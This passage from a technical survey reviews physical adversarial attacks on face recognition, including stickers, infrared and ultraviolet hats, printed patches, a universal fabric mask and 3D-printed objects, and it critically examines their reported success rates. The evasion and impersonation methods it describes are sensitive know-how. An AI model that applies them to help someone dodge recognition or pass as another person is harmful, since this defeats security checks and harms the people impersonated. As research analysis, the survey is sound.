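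Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, a study of eyeglasses with a built-in infrared laser, that hat stickers covering 10% of the pixels did better than those covering 6%. *AdvHat* gives no such percentages and reports only that the similarity was lower when the sticker took up more of the photograph.

Komkov and Petiushko also ran the photographs from the main test through other publicly available face recognisers, which had different designs and training data. The stickers lowered the similarity on these too, but by less than on the network they were made for.

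A lower similarity can still be above the threshold, so the drop alone doesn't show that the other models failed to recognise the people. The paper claims only that they were less recognisable to those models.

The researchers didn't try to hide the face from a detector and left that for future work.

### Infrared lamps under the peak

*Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) used light instead of paper a year before *AdvHat*, with infrared LEDs fixed under the peak of a cap to shine on the wearer's face. People can't see infrared light, but many cameras detect it because the red, green and blue units in their sensors all respond to it, the blue ones most strongly. In the picture, each LED produces a light purple spot on the skin.

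To dodge recognition, the team used light to disrupt the program that locates landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, which their system ran before comparing a face. Three lamps were enough to make the program fail. One experimenter wore the cap for a five-second video and turned his head as far as he could, and the program found no face in any frame. The paper reports this as a dodging success rate of 100%, but the figure comes from one clip of one person.

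This also differs from what the hat sticker achieved. Wang, Liu and colleagues count it as denial of service rather than dodging, because the system never compares the face. They give the example of a gate that opens only when it detects a face that is not on a list of banned people, so it stays shut for someone whose face the camera can't find. To get in, a banned person would need the system to find their face but fail to match it, which is what *AdvHat* aims for.

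A better detector may also defeat this kind of attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested two newer detectors, MTCNN and RetinaFace, on published pictures of an older device, glasses fitted with infrared lamps. Both detectors found the faces. But the glasses shone light into the camera, while the cap shines it onto the skin, so the result may not apply to the cap.

For impersonation, Zhou and colleagues had to choose each spot's horizontal and vertical position, size and brightness. They attacked FaceNet, a Google embedding network whose weights they had. Their software models each spot as a circle that is brightest in the middle and fades outwards. With four values for each of five spots and one setting for overall strength, it adjusts 21 numbers. The hat sticker has more than a million, because each of its 360,000 pixels has three colour values.

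FaceNet measures similarity by the squared distance between two embeddings, so smaller values mean more similar faces, the opposite of cosine similarity. Zhou and colleagues treated two pictures as the same person when this squared distance was below 1.242. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 · cos(a, b), so this threshold is equivalent to a cosine similarity of about 0.38.

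The experimenter tried to impersonate four people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs. The team chose them at random from those who already resembled him, with distances between the threshold and 1.4. Three lamps were enough, and he had up to ten minutes per target to adjust them in front of a computer. The software compared photographs taken with the lamps on and off, then showed him which way to move each spot of light and his current distance from the target.

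All four impersonations got below the threshold. Setting the lamps by eye rarely achieved this, and in one case the software's guidance wasn't enough either, so the experimenter had to keep adjusting them by hand while watching the distance. The result therefore depends on having a copy of the model to practise with.

The abstract of *Invisible Mask* also gives a success rate of over 70%. This comes from a simulation in which the team added computed spots to photographs of three volunteers and tried to match the altered photographs to people in the collection. The rate holds only for the most similar targets.

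| Distance to the target before the attack | Equivalent cosine | Volunteer 1 | Volunteer 2 | Volunteer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.242 to 1.4 | 0.38 to 0.30 | 74.73% | 75.97% | 73.09% |
| 1.4 to 1.55 | 0.30 to 0.23 | 48.07% | 46.82% | 46.76% |
| 1.55 to 1.7 | 0.23 to 0.15 | 14.17% | 19.03% | 19.45% |

The team left out targets at a distance of more than 1.7 from the attacker, and recommends that the attacker instead find an accomplice who looks more like the target. On average, the spots reduced the distance by about 0.23, whoever the attacker was. Zhou and colleagues attribute the limited success to how few things the lamps can vary. They also think this simplicity makes the attack more tolerant of errors, which seems plausible, since a broad spot of light is much easier to reproduce than a detailed pattern.

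Zhou and colleagues computed every attack for a particular person, although the attacker could choose only among people who already looked similar. Wang, Liu and colleagues are therefore not quite right to class this as untargeted impersonation, in which the attacker passes for anybody on the list. The critics have a stronger objection, which is that nobody checked the simulation against physical attacks on the same targets.

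Zhou and colleagues limited their tests for medical reasons. They estimated that the lamps put about 2,100 watts per square metre on the skin, roughly 50% more than sunlight. They didn't want to expose volunteers to this, and their experimenter took a five-minute break after every minute of light. They don't know whether longer use would harm the eyes or skin.

### A second infrared hat, which made recognition easier

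Frearson and Nguyen (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light*, built a similar hat but assumed no access to the recogniser's weights. They searched for lamp positions that would lower the confidence of a separate face detector, and hoped the same positions would disrupt the recogniser. Frearson was the only wearer. The recogniser was a version of FaceNet trained to identify him and 1,150 other people.

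In a first trial with the lamps in random positions, the detector's confidence that a face was present fell by 24.65%, while the recogniser's confidence that the face was his rose by 15.45%. The computed positions didn't help much. The recogniser's confidence rose from 43.0% to 47.9% from the front and from 24.3% to 55.6% from the left. The detector's confidence stayed above 99% in both views.

Some of this may be chance. The researchers later found that a slight head movement, without any attack, could change the recogniser's confidence by almost 20%. Still, the search wrongly assumed that whatever makes a face harder to find also makes it harder to identify.

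The lamps had practical problems too. Zhou and colleagues found that every laptop and phone camera they tried was sensitive to infrared, including the one in a MacBook Pro. Frearson and Nguyen also used a MacBook Pro but had to work in dim light, because its filter blocks much of the infrared until the surroundings get dark. Even in complete darkness, the light barely reached below the nose. They gave up the hat and switched to a green laser pointer, whose light, unlike infrared, is visible to everyone.

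### Ultraviolet light and black-box models

In *Omni-Angle Assault*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) return to the black-box problem with UVHat, a hat that carries ultraviolet emitters. The attacker has to choose the emitters' positions, strength and wavelength, and the result also depends on the distance to the camera. Trying every combination on a real hat would take far too long.

The team therefore simulates the lights using video interpolation, a technique that generates frames between existing ones, and places them on a curved surface that represents the head. A reinforcement learning program then searches through the settings. It tries a setting, receives a score for the outcome, and gradually favours the kinds of settings that scored well. Because it needs only the score and no gradients, it can work without access to the attacked model's weights.

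According to the abstract, UVHat "substantially improves the attack success rate in black-box settings" and works from several angles, but the abstract gives no figure for the improvement. If this result holds up, UVHat goes further than the other hats, because *AdvHat* only weakened recognition on networks other than its own, and Frearson and Nguyen's search often had the opposite effect. *Omni-Angle Assault* also claims, in its summary for lay readers, that the wearer can look completely normal.

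### What each hat needs and who can see it

| Hat | What the attacker needs | Outcome of the physical tests | What a passer-by sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvHat* | The model's weights, photographs of the wearer, a colour printer | Ten people, with a similarity above 0.2 for only one | A patterned sticker on a hat pulled down to the eyes |
| Infrared cap | The model's weights, lamps and a battery, and for impersonation a photograph of the target | One person, with no face found in one clip and four of four impersonations | A cap with small lenses under the peak |
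| Frearson and Nguyen's hat | A face detector to practise on, lamps and a battery, dim light | One person, whom the recogniser identified more confidently in two views | A hat with lamps on the brim |
| UVHat | No weights, ultraviolet emitters | A higher success rate in black-box tests, without a figure in the abstract | A hat with emitters |

Wang, Liu and colleagues rate the printed sticker as conspicuous and the infrared cap as inconspicuous. They consider both cheap and sensitive to disturbances from the surroundings. The visibility ratings make sense for people standing nearby, but a colourful sticker on a hat is not unusual, and the way the wearer has to pull the hat down may attract more attention than the pattern.

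The infrared cap looks more suspicious than the sticker to someone watching the camera footage, because its light appears as purple spots on the wearer's face, while the sticker looks like part of a hat. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment software can find such spots in a picture, so an operator could use the same method to flag them.

The infrared cap is more flexible than the printed sticker. A sticker can't be changed, and another wearer needs a new one. With the cap, the attacker can switch to a different target by computing new lamp positions, which takes about 100 seconds for the standard 200 rounds, and then moving the lamps. Neither hat works off the shelf. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), a study of patterns worn on the face itself, criticizes physical attacks in general for often requiring fabrication, special equipment or a separate computation for each person.

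*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing* (2025) describes printable textures for shirts, trousers and hats that lower a detector's confidence throughout a video of someone walking. The method simulates cloth movement and changes in light and camera angle, and optimises the pattern over the whole sequence. *AdvHat*, by comparison, treats the sticker as a rigid curved sheet and optimises it for single pictures. The clothing attack targets detection, not face recognition, so its results don't show whether a similar hat could keep a system from matching a face it has already found.

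## Where on the face do printed patches work, and do they fool models the attacker cannot inspect?

*AdvHat* put its pattern on a hat, above the eyes. In the same year, *On adversarial patches* (Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues, 2019), also co-written by Petiushko, moved the pattern onto the face itself. The team attacked a publicly available ArcFace network, whose weights they had, with paper patches on the forehead, across the nose, and on the front of an oversized pair of glasses.

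### Forehead, glasses and nose

The patches are grey, because the team gave up colour altogether to avoid the errors that printers and cameras introduce.

*AdvHat* used a formula for the bend of the sticker, while Pautov and colleagues measured the bend. They printed a chessboard, wore it where the patch would go, photographed it with the head in several positions and marked the corners of the squares in every photograph. Four corners determine how a flat square looks in perspective, and each small square is nearly flat even where the whole sheet curves, so the software could fit the patch to the face one square at a time. The front of the glasses doesn't bend, so a single large square was enough.

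The rest resembles *AdvHat*. The attack raises or lowers a cosine similarity and penalises total variation. The paper prints the similarity terms with the wrong sign, so using them as printed would make a dodger easier to recognise.

Pautov and Melnikov wore the patches themselves. Before the attack, their similarity to their own records was between 0.65 and 0.70, and their similarity to the people they wanted to impersonate was below 0.30. The table gives their average similarities with the patch on.

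| Patch | Compared with | Photographs used to compute the patch | New photographs, patch added in software | Photographs of the printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, 16.5 × 6.4 cm | the wearer's own record | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Glasses | the target's record | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Forehead, 14 × 5 cm | the wearer's own record | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Forehead | the target's record | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

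The 0.22 is odd, since a patch should do best on the photographs used to compute it. It may be a misprint.

With the printed patches, the wearer looked slightly more like the target than like himself. The margin is only 0.06 to 0.07, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, based on five photographs of the glasses and three of the forehead patch. At a threshold of 0.328, the loosest that *AdvHat* lists for ArcFace, both patches would on average just succeed at impersonation, but a noticeably stricter system would reject the wearer.

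The nose patch failed. A strip less than 4.2 cm high didn't work even in the image file, and larger strips didn't work once printed. Pautov and colleagues conclude that patches work better when they are bigger and closer to the eyes, which matches the low position of the sticker in *AdvHat*. But the nose is also the most sharply curved of the three places, so the flat squares may have fitted it badly, and the experiment can't show whether the location or the fit caused the failure.

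### Three small stickers instead of one large one

Printed patches can work on the bridge of the nose. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) split the pattern into three small stickers with a method called FaceAdv, described in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*.

To find which parts of the face matter to each recogniser, they first used Guided Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the regions of a picture that most affect a network's output. They picked five places near the highlighted regions that would leave the eyes and mouth uncovered: the two brow ridges, the bridge of the nose, and the two folds that run from the nose to the corners of the mouth. They then tested all ten combinations of three places on digital images, with five attackers and two targets.

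The best patch positions depended on the network. For FaceNet, they were both brows and the bridge of the nose. For ArcFace, they were the left brow, the bridge of the nose and the left fold. For CosFace, another embedding network, they were both brows and the left fold. All three sets included at least one brow.

The corners of square stickers would extend into the eyes. FaceAdv therefore trains one network to draw each sticker with an outline, and a second to tell these outlines from real circles, squares, pentagons, hexagons and heptagons. The first network learns to draw outlines that pass as real ones, which keeps the stickers easy to cut out without restricting the picture inside. The team also tried to make the stickers look like cartoon characters or national flags, but every attempt failed.

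Software simulates wearing the stickers by estimating the face's 3D shape and lighting from a single photograph, then laying the stickers on that shape and shading them to match. It adds only the stickers to the original photograph, because redrawing the whole face lost details such as wrinkles.

Ten students wore the printed stickers half a metre from a camera. Shen and colleagues had full access to the three networks and had added a classifier to each that chose among 153 people, including the students. For comparison, they rebuilt Sharif and colleagues' 2019 eyeglass attack and checked that it still fooled an older network.

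| Network | Stickers, dodging | Stickers, impersonation | Glasses, dodging | Glasses, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 75% | 4.17% | 50% | 0% |
| CosFace | 100% | 29.17% | 50% | 0% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 54.17% | 62.5% | 0% |

Zheng and colleagues claim that eyeglass frames fail against modern embedding networks. In this test the frames failed at impersonation but still hid the wearer's identity about half the time.

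The stickers were much less effective at impersonation once printed. In the image files, they had succeeded in 63% of cases against ArcFace, 89% against CosFace and 95% against FaceNet. Increasing the side of each sticker from 80 to 100 pixels also raised the impersonation rate against ArcFace in the image files from 17% to 57%.

Conditions such as distance and head angle mattered most for attacks on ArcFace. The success rate for dodging fell from 87.5% at 30 cm to 37.5% at 70 cm, while dodging the other two networks worked every time at all three distances. Two of the three stickers for ArcFace sit on the left of the face. The success rate for impersonation rose to 29% when the wearers turned that side toward the camera and dropped to zero when they turned the other way.

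The precision of these percentages is misleading. The paper defines them as shares of video frames, with about 110 frames per video, yet nearly all the printed results are multiples of one eighth for dodging and one twenty-fourth for impersonation. Eight wearers with three impersonation targets each would produce such numbers if every attempt were scored as a success or failure. If the team counted this way, the 4.17% for ArcFace is one success in 24 attempts.

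### Modelling colour, and starting with the easy cases

Zheng and colleagues used a method called PadvFace to make forehead stickers in colour, which Pautov and colleagues had given up. The team printed a palette of colours, photographed it, and trained a small network to predict how each colour looks once printed and photographed. The software applies this network to every simulated sticker, then bends and tilts the sticker and pastes it onto a face. The full version also varies the brightness and contrast, and uses photographs of the wearer with neutral, happy and sad expressions and with an open mouth.

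PadvFace also changes how the attacker averages over conditions. Standard expectation over transformation (EOT) gives every simulated view the same weight. Zheng and colleagues argue that the hard views can then spoil the search early on, and they give condition i the weight

pᵢ = 1 − Lᵢ / λ, or zero if this is negative

Here Lᵢ measures how badly the attack is doing in that condition. For dodging, it is (1 + cos)/2, where cos is the similarity to the wearer's own record. λ starts low and rises in stages. If the similarity is 0.2 in one view and 0.6 in another, L is 0.6 and 0.8. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.4 and 0.2, so the easier view counts twice as much as the harder one. With λ = 4, the weights are 0.85 and 0.80, so the two views count almost equally.

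Earlier studies had asked people to turn their heads, which nobody can repeat exactly. In the PadvFace tests, wearers sat still while a camera moved along a cross-shaped rail, up to 5 degrees to either side and 2 degrees up or down. The tests used 5,880 pictures of ten people, compared with 128 pictures in *AdvHat*. Stickers made for the same ten people with *AdvHat*'s method lowered the average similarity to the wearer's own record to 0.38, while PadvFace lowered it to 0.31. For impersonation, the average similarity to the target was 0.24 with *AdvHat*'s method and 0.30 with PadvFace.

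These numbers aren't directly comparable with those in *AdvHat*, where nine of ten wearers ended below 0.2. Zheng and colleagues took the reference photograph in the same laboratory set-up as the test pictures, which helps explain why bare faces scored as high as 0.92. The sticker therefore had to lower their scores more to reach the same level.

Modelling the colours lowered the similarity by another 0.03 to 0.07 for the three people in that comparison. Including varied expressions and lighting lowered it by 0.05 to 0.12, also for three people.

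The case for starting with easy conditions is weaker, because Zheng and colleagues support it with a curve computed for one wearer. Their physical results, if anything, favor ordinary EOT. For three people, stickers made with ordinary EOT gave similarities of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.16, and stickers made with the matching version that starts with easy conditions gave 0.27, 0.33 and 0.20. The two sets may come from different sessions, so this doesn't show that the ordering does harm, but the gain remains unproven in physical tests.

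Zheng and colleagues did not try to disguise the stickers because they found the attack "far from satisfactory" even without that requirement.

### One fabric mask for every wearer

All the patches described so far must be computed separately for each wearer. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) computed a single pattern for all wearers and printed it on a cloth face mask, which hardly stood out during the COVID-19 pandemic.

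The method averages over people as well as over views. In each round, the software takes a random batch from 500 photographs of 100 people, half of them women, and reconstructs each face in 3D. It maps the face onto a flat image, adds the mask with small random shifts, rotations and colour changes, and converts the result back into a picture of the face. It then changes the mask to lower the average similarity between each masked face and that person's own record. Because the same mask has to work on everyone, it can't depend on the shape of one person's nose or chin.

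In image files, the mask lowered average similarity on an ArcFace network from about 0.7 to about 0.1. A mask computed for one person lowered it by about another 0.1, so an attacker loses little by making one mask for everyone.

In the physical test, 15 men and 15 women each walked down a long corridor towards a network camera, once in each kind of mask and once without a mask. The stored records included photographs of them with an ordinary mask drawn on, which makes the attack harder. At the decision threshold of 0.38, the system wrongly accepted one face in a hundred.

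| Worn in the corridor | Share of frames in which the system recognised the person |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.83% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.76% |
| Blue disposable mask | 53.04% |
| Mask printed with the lower half of a man's face | 30.85% |
| Mask printed with the lower half of a woman's face | 28.36% |
| Computed pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Computed pattern on paper | 4.61% |

This is the most informative of the physical tests because its controls separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the face, which can't be done with the *AdvHat* figures. A plain blue mask lowered recognition by about 22 percentage points, and random colours did no more than plain blue. Printing a stranger's nose, mouth and chin on the mask lowered it by about another 23 points, and the computed pattern by a further 24. A large part of the effect can therefore be achieved without optimisation,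 by printing someone else's face on the mask.

The system had to recognise someone in seven out of ten consecutive frames to identify them. It identified only one of the 30 people who wore the fabric mask. No control mask hid more than five people, because one such run of frames anywhere in the corridor was enough to identify the wearer.

The team also used software to paint a blue mask over the fabric mask in the corridor footage, and the share of recognised frames rose from 5.72% to 57.3%. The uncovered part of the face still held enough information to identify many of the wearers, but the fabric mask's pattern had kept the model from using it.

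The mask is also an exception to the rule that patches should sit close to the eyes. It covers none of the brow or forehead but still works very well, probably because it fills so much of the picture.

### Why patches weaken on other networks

Zolfi and colleagues tested their masks on networks they hadn't used to design them. A mask made on an ArcFace network with 100 layers lowered the similarity to 0.17 on a version with 50 layers and 0.18 on one with 34, but only to 0.28 on one with 18. A mask made on MagFace, which has the same basic design but a different training objective, lowered it to 0.07 on MagFace itself, 0.20 on CosFace and 0.26 on ArcFace. When they ran the faces from the corridor through other networks, the masks worked about as well as on the original.

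The attacks transferred well, but all nine networks in the study are ResNets, a common family of designs. *FACESEC* found that an attack's success depends heavily on knowing the design, so these conditions were fairly favorable to an attacker.

PadvFace's stickers lost more of their effect on other networks. Zheng and colleagues computed the stickers using ArcFace. On average, the stickers raised similarity to the impersonation target by 0.21 on that network and by 0.08 to 0.12 on three others.

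In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) studied why patches can fail when the attacker can't send the target model any test pictures. The attacker must then compute the patch on a substitute network and rely on it to fool the target too. The search finds patterns that exploit peculiarities of the substitute, so the patch may not work on the target.

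Two experiments with patches shaped like eyeglass frames support this diagnosis. The first limited how far each pixel could change from the attacker's own photograph. Raising the limit improved success on other networks up to about 40 steps out of 255, but raising it further reduced success, even though the attacker had more freedom. The second experiment changed only the starting point of the search. Starting from the target's face instead of the attacker's raised the success of patches made on ArcFace and tested on CosFace from 37% to 50%, which shows that better patches existed but the ordinary search had missed them.

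### Searching the code of a face generator

Their remedy, GenAP, restricts the search to patches that look like parts of a face. It uses an image generator, a network that turns a short code into a realistic picture. The one in the main tests, StyleGAN2, had learned from photographs of faces. A change to its code changes whole features, such as the thickness of the eyebrows or the colour of the eyes. With h for the generator and s for the code, the attacked picture becomes

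x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · h(s)

This is the usual formula for a patch, with M as the stencil and x as the photograph, except that h(s) replaces the freely chosen pattern p. In each round, the generator draws a face from the current code, and the software cuts out the part inside the stencil and pastes it onto the attacker's photograph. The substitute network then computes a similarity score. The attacker backpropagates the gradient of this score through the pixels and the generator to the code, then adjusts the code, so no single pixel can change on its own.

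Xiao and colleagues expected different recognisers to respond more similarly to face-like features than to arbitrary speckle, because all of them have learned from faces. They compared GenAP with their best pixel-based patches on 400 pairs of photographs for each kind of attack. Every patch in the table below is shaped like an eyeglass frame and was made using ArcFace. Aliyun, like Face++, is a commercial service. The "pasted" column shows a simple control, in which the researchers copied the frame-shaped region from the target's photograph onto the attacker's.

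| Attacked system | Dodging, pixels | Dodging, GenAP | Impersonation, pasted | Impersonation, pixels | Impersonation, GenAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 29.75% | 61.00% | 37.00% | 49.75% | 58.25% |
| FaceNet | 70.50% | 93.75% | 30.00% | 34.25% | 46.25% |
| Face++ | 16.25% | 79.75% | 24.25% | 25.25% | 34.25% |
| Aliyun | 73.50% | 99.00% | 9.00% | 7.50% | 17.00% |

The gain is large for dodging, especially against Face++, but modest for impersonation, and most impersonation attempts against the commercial services still failed.

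Success also depends on the substitute model. When the researchers computed the patches on FaceNet, GenAP patches let the attacker pass for the target on ArcFace in 27.5% of cases and pixel-based patches in 30%. Pasting on the target's features worked in 47.25%. The paper states that GenAP significantly outperforms pasting, which is true of patches computed on ArcFace or CosFace but not on FaceNet.

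A further test shows that training the generator on faces matters, not just the smaller search space. The team replaced the face generator with a StyleGAN2 trained on pictures of cars. Its patches still fooled ArcFace, the network used to make them, in 98.5% of impersonation attempts. But they fooled CosFace in only 9.5% and FaceNet in 10.75%, far below the rates for both the face generator's patches and the pixel-based patches. Patches from a generator with random settings didn't reliably fool even ArcFace.

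The tests above were all digital. In the physical test, one volunteer wore printed eyeglass frames and tried to pass for three people. The researchers computed the frames on ArcFace and measured similarity to the target on CosFace and FaceNet, across 100 video frames each. GenAP scored higher than direct pixel optimization in five of the six comparisons. In one, similarity rose from −0.04 to 0.25, but in two of the others the difference was about 0.03 or less. GenAP's scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.33. The paper gives no success rates for this test, so the results show that some of the advantage survives printing, but not that the volunteer would have got past either system.

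### An ordinary sticker in a computed place

In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) used ordinary decorative stickers and computed only where to put them and at what angle. Since the attacker computes no pattern, the attack doesn't depend on printing one in accurate colours.

The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but must be able to query it and see the names and scores it returns. The search starts with 120 random patch placements on a photograph of the wearer. It keeps the placements that most reduce the wearer's score, then generates new ones by combining them and trying nearby spots. If someone else's score gets close to the wearer's, the search switches to making that person the top match. It runs for at most 30 rounds.

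Good patch placements cluster together, so it helps to search near one that works. Wei and colleagues tried every permitted position on 1,000 faces from each of two public collections. Among the faces where some position fooled FaceNet, the working positions formed clusters on about 97%, and a single cluster on about 60%.

The clusters of successful placements could be almost anywhere on the face. Depending on the sticker, 24 to 29% of the successful placements were between the eyebrows, 17 to 20% on the forehead, about 20% on each cheek and 11 to 15% on the chin. These figures are shares of all successes rather than success rates for each area, and the areas differ in size. Still, they suggest that the best spot depends more on the wearer than on any general rule.

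With the most effective sticker, the attack hid the wearer in 76% of image files against FaceNet, 70% against CosFace and 64% against SphereFace, after an average of about 480 to 630 queries. Checking every position at 30 angles took about 11,600 queries and raised the FaceNet figure only to 79.5%, so this sticker failed at every position on about one face in five. Against a commercial service, dodging succeeded in up to 46% of cases and impersonation in up to 40%. However, the impersonation target was always the person the system already ranked second, which is much easier than impersonating someone the attacker chooses.

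The reported success rates are higher in the physical tests than in the digital ones. Nine people wore the stickers and moved their heads, and the attack fooled FaceNet in 93 to 98% of video frames and the other two networks in 82 to 91%. Wei and colleagues describe these as results for "some subjects". They may have tested only people for whom the search had already found a working placement, which would explain the difference.

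They also repeated the search without simulating how the sticker bends around the face. The resulting placements were worse, but they still fooled the networks in 33 to 60% of frames. Even a poorly placed sticker can therefore cause many recognition errors, at least when the system has to pick a name from a list.

Wei and colleagues report that stickers made with *AdvHat*'s method fooled FaceNet in 29% of cases, against 76% for their own method. The comparison is unfair because they computed the *AdvHat* stickers on one network and tried them on another, while their own method could query the target hundreds of times for each face. The gap shows how much those queries help, but it is little evidence of whether computing a sticker's pattern works better than computing its position.

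Both black-box approaches work. GenAP does not need to query the target, but it rarely achieves impersonation on the commercial services. Wei and colleagues' search needs a system that returns its scores and allows repeated queries.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

The networks in these tests, such as FaceNet, CosFace and ArcFace, date from 2015 to 2019, so the success rates may not hold for recognisers in use in 2026.

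*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) objects to fabrication and separate computations for each person, which these patches require to different degrees. FaceAdv and PadvFace require both printing and a new computation for each wearer. The fabric mask has to be printed but also works on people it wasn't computed for. An ordinary sticker needs no printing, but the attacker has to run a new search for each face.

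Like Wei and colleagues' search, the ultraviolet hat of Yuan and colleagues (2025) does not need the model's weights. The disguises of Petrelli and colleagues (2026) use no optimised pattern, much like the corridor masks printed with a stranger's face.

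## What have 3D-printed objects shown?

Paper patches are flat and have to bend around a head. With a 3D printer, an attacker can make an object that already fits the head, or one whose shape is computed as part of the attack. The first 3D-printed adversarial objects were toys. Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle and a baseball that it classified as an espresso.

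### Colouring a toy through a renderer

The team kept the toys' ordinary shapes and changed only the texture, which is the flat picture that graphics software wraps around a 3D shape. A renderer then computes what a camera would see from a given position. To improve the texture, the attacker needs to know how each of its dots affects the rendered picture. For one pose and one set of lights, the relation is

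picture = M · x + b

Here x lists the brightness of every dot in the texture, M gives how much each dot contributes to each pixel of the picture, and b is the part of the picture the texture doesn't affect, such as the background.

Take an invented texture of four dots with brightness 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.4, and a picture of three pixels:

- The first pixel covers the first two dots equally, so its brightness is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.
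- The second pixel shows the third dot in light shadow, at 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8.
- The third pixel shows a background with a brightness of 0.9.

If a brighter first pixel would make the label "rifle" more likely, the software brightens the first two dots by equal amounts. The fourth dot is on the back of the toy, so the software doesn't change it until a pose brings it into view. The attacker therefore needs poses that show every side of the toy.

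Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to output M, which records the part of the texture each pixel shows. They then used expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging over 40 views at each step. Rendering new views takes time, so they reused up to 32 of the 40 from one step to the next.

They first tried this in simulation on ten objects, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 randomly chosen target categories for each. On average, the classifier reported the target in 83.4% of random views and the true category in 1.1%. With the original textures, it was right in 68.8% of views. Success varied a lot between textures, and a few did far worse than average.

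The rendered objects also needed a more visible change than the flat pictures in the team's earlier test. Measured in a colour space that approximates human vision, the average difference per pixel was about a hundred times larger.

For the printed toys, the simulation also included camera noise, different lighting and random colour errors. The team chose both target categories at random. They photographed each toy 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down.

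| Toy | Target | Classified as the target | Classified as something else | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier correctly recognised prints with the original textures every time, so the printing doesn't explain the errors. It gave many of the photographs in the "something else" column labels close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery".

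The team's 2017 blog post, labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects*, says the classifier identifies the turtle as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso at every angle. The published counts contradict both claims, since the classifier gave other answers for 18 photographs of the turtle and 41 of the baseball.

The classifier was InceptionV3, a general object classifier trained on ImageNet, and the team had its weights. InceptionV3 can't identify people, so the toys were a physical attack, but not on a face classifier. There appears to be no published test of a 3D-printed toy on one. A turtle would be poorly suited to such a test, because a face detector would normally discard the picture before it reached the recogniser.

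Most later work on whole-object textures doesn't involve faces either. *Tex3D* (2026) computes textures for everyday objects to mislead models that control robots. In its comparisons, flat patches were more sensitive to changes in viewpoint and slight misplacement than textures covering the whole object. This is expected, since a patch disappears from view when the object turns and a full texture doesn't.

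### Testing a patch on a simulated head

A face is harder to simulate than a toy because the attacker starts with a living person instead of a 3D model. In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the head from a single photograph. Their method, Face3DAdv, searches for an input code that makes a 3D face generator render a face matching the photograph, both in its pixels and in a face recogniser's embedding. The result is a shape s and a texture t.

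The software pastes a patch into the texture and renders the head with different poses and lights. For impersonation, it looks for the texture t* that minimises

E_{V,L} [ |f(R(s, t*; V, L)) − f(x_b)|² ]

- V is a viewpoint, L is a lighting condition, and E_{V,L} is the average over them.
- R is the renderer.
- f turns a picture into an embedding.
- x_b is a photograph of the target.

Only the texture inside the patch changes. The researchers also considered changing the shape there, but kept it fixed because they found that changing it over many steps made the patch stop fitting the rest of the face.

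Face3DAdv samples difficult conditions more often, whereas Zheng and colleagues started with easy ones when making their PadvFace stickers. The chance of drawing a condition is proportional to e^J, where J is the squared distance to the target in that condition. If the cosine similarity to the target is 0.6 in one view and 0.2 in another, the squared distances are 0.8 and 1.6, so the software draws the second view e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as often.

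This made little difference. It raised success on CosFace from 84.90% to 87.19% when head tilt varied, and lowered success on FaceNet by 0.15 points when light varied. There is no good evidence for either the easy-first or the hard-first approach.

The simulator also allows attacks to be compared under identical conditions. Yang and colleagues used 200 faces and 37,600 rendered pictures, with the head turned or tilted by up to 15 degrees and the light coming from different sides. One test combined all three variations, using eyeglass-shaped patches computed on CosFace. Patches optimised with ordinary EOT, which uses 2D transformations, achieved impersonation on CosFace in 59.71% of pictures. Adding 3D views to the optimisation raised this to 71.03%.

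On ArcFace, which the attack hadn't used, the 3D views alone raised success only from 14.20% to 15.18%. Success reached 31.30% when the researchers also searched the latent space of a face generator, as GenAP does. Realistic poses therefore helped mainly on the network the attacker had, while most of the gain on ArcFace came from the face-like patterns.

The simulated hats usefully extend the *AdvHat* results, which covered only dodging, to impersonation. The attacker again computed the pattern on CosFace. In the mixed conditions, *AdvHat*'s method succeeded on CosFace in 39.44% of pictures and Face3DAdv succeeded in 56.45%. But *AdvHat*'s method did better when only the light varied (89.76% against 80.00%) and slightly better when the head only turned sideways, so the paper's claim that Face3DAdv is consistently better is wrong for these two cases. On the other networks, neither hat method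 succeeded in more than 13% of pictures in any condition.

For the physical test, five volunteers each tried to impersonate one person. The researchers 3D-printed glasses to match the simulation and stuck them to the volunteers' faces. Against CosFace, the attack succeeded in 64.62% of cases with varied tilt, 69.37% with varied turning and 72.40% with varied light. The corresponding rates for GenAP were 42.43%, 53.50% and 57.70%. The improvement is large, but the test used only five pairs of people, and another five could give quite different rates.

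### Letting the shape change too

*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, 2023) extended the attack from colours to 3D shape. The method, AT3D, prints a mesh, a surface made of many small triangles. The attacker wears it over the eyes, the eyes and nose, or the lower face like a respirator.

The researchers tried computing the mesh by letting every point move and change colour independently. For a mesh of 10,000 points, that means adjusting 30,000 coordinates and as many colour values. The resulting surfaces had stray points and parts that passed through each other, and the search tended to stall at poor solutions.

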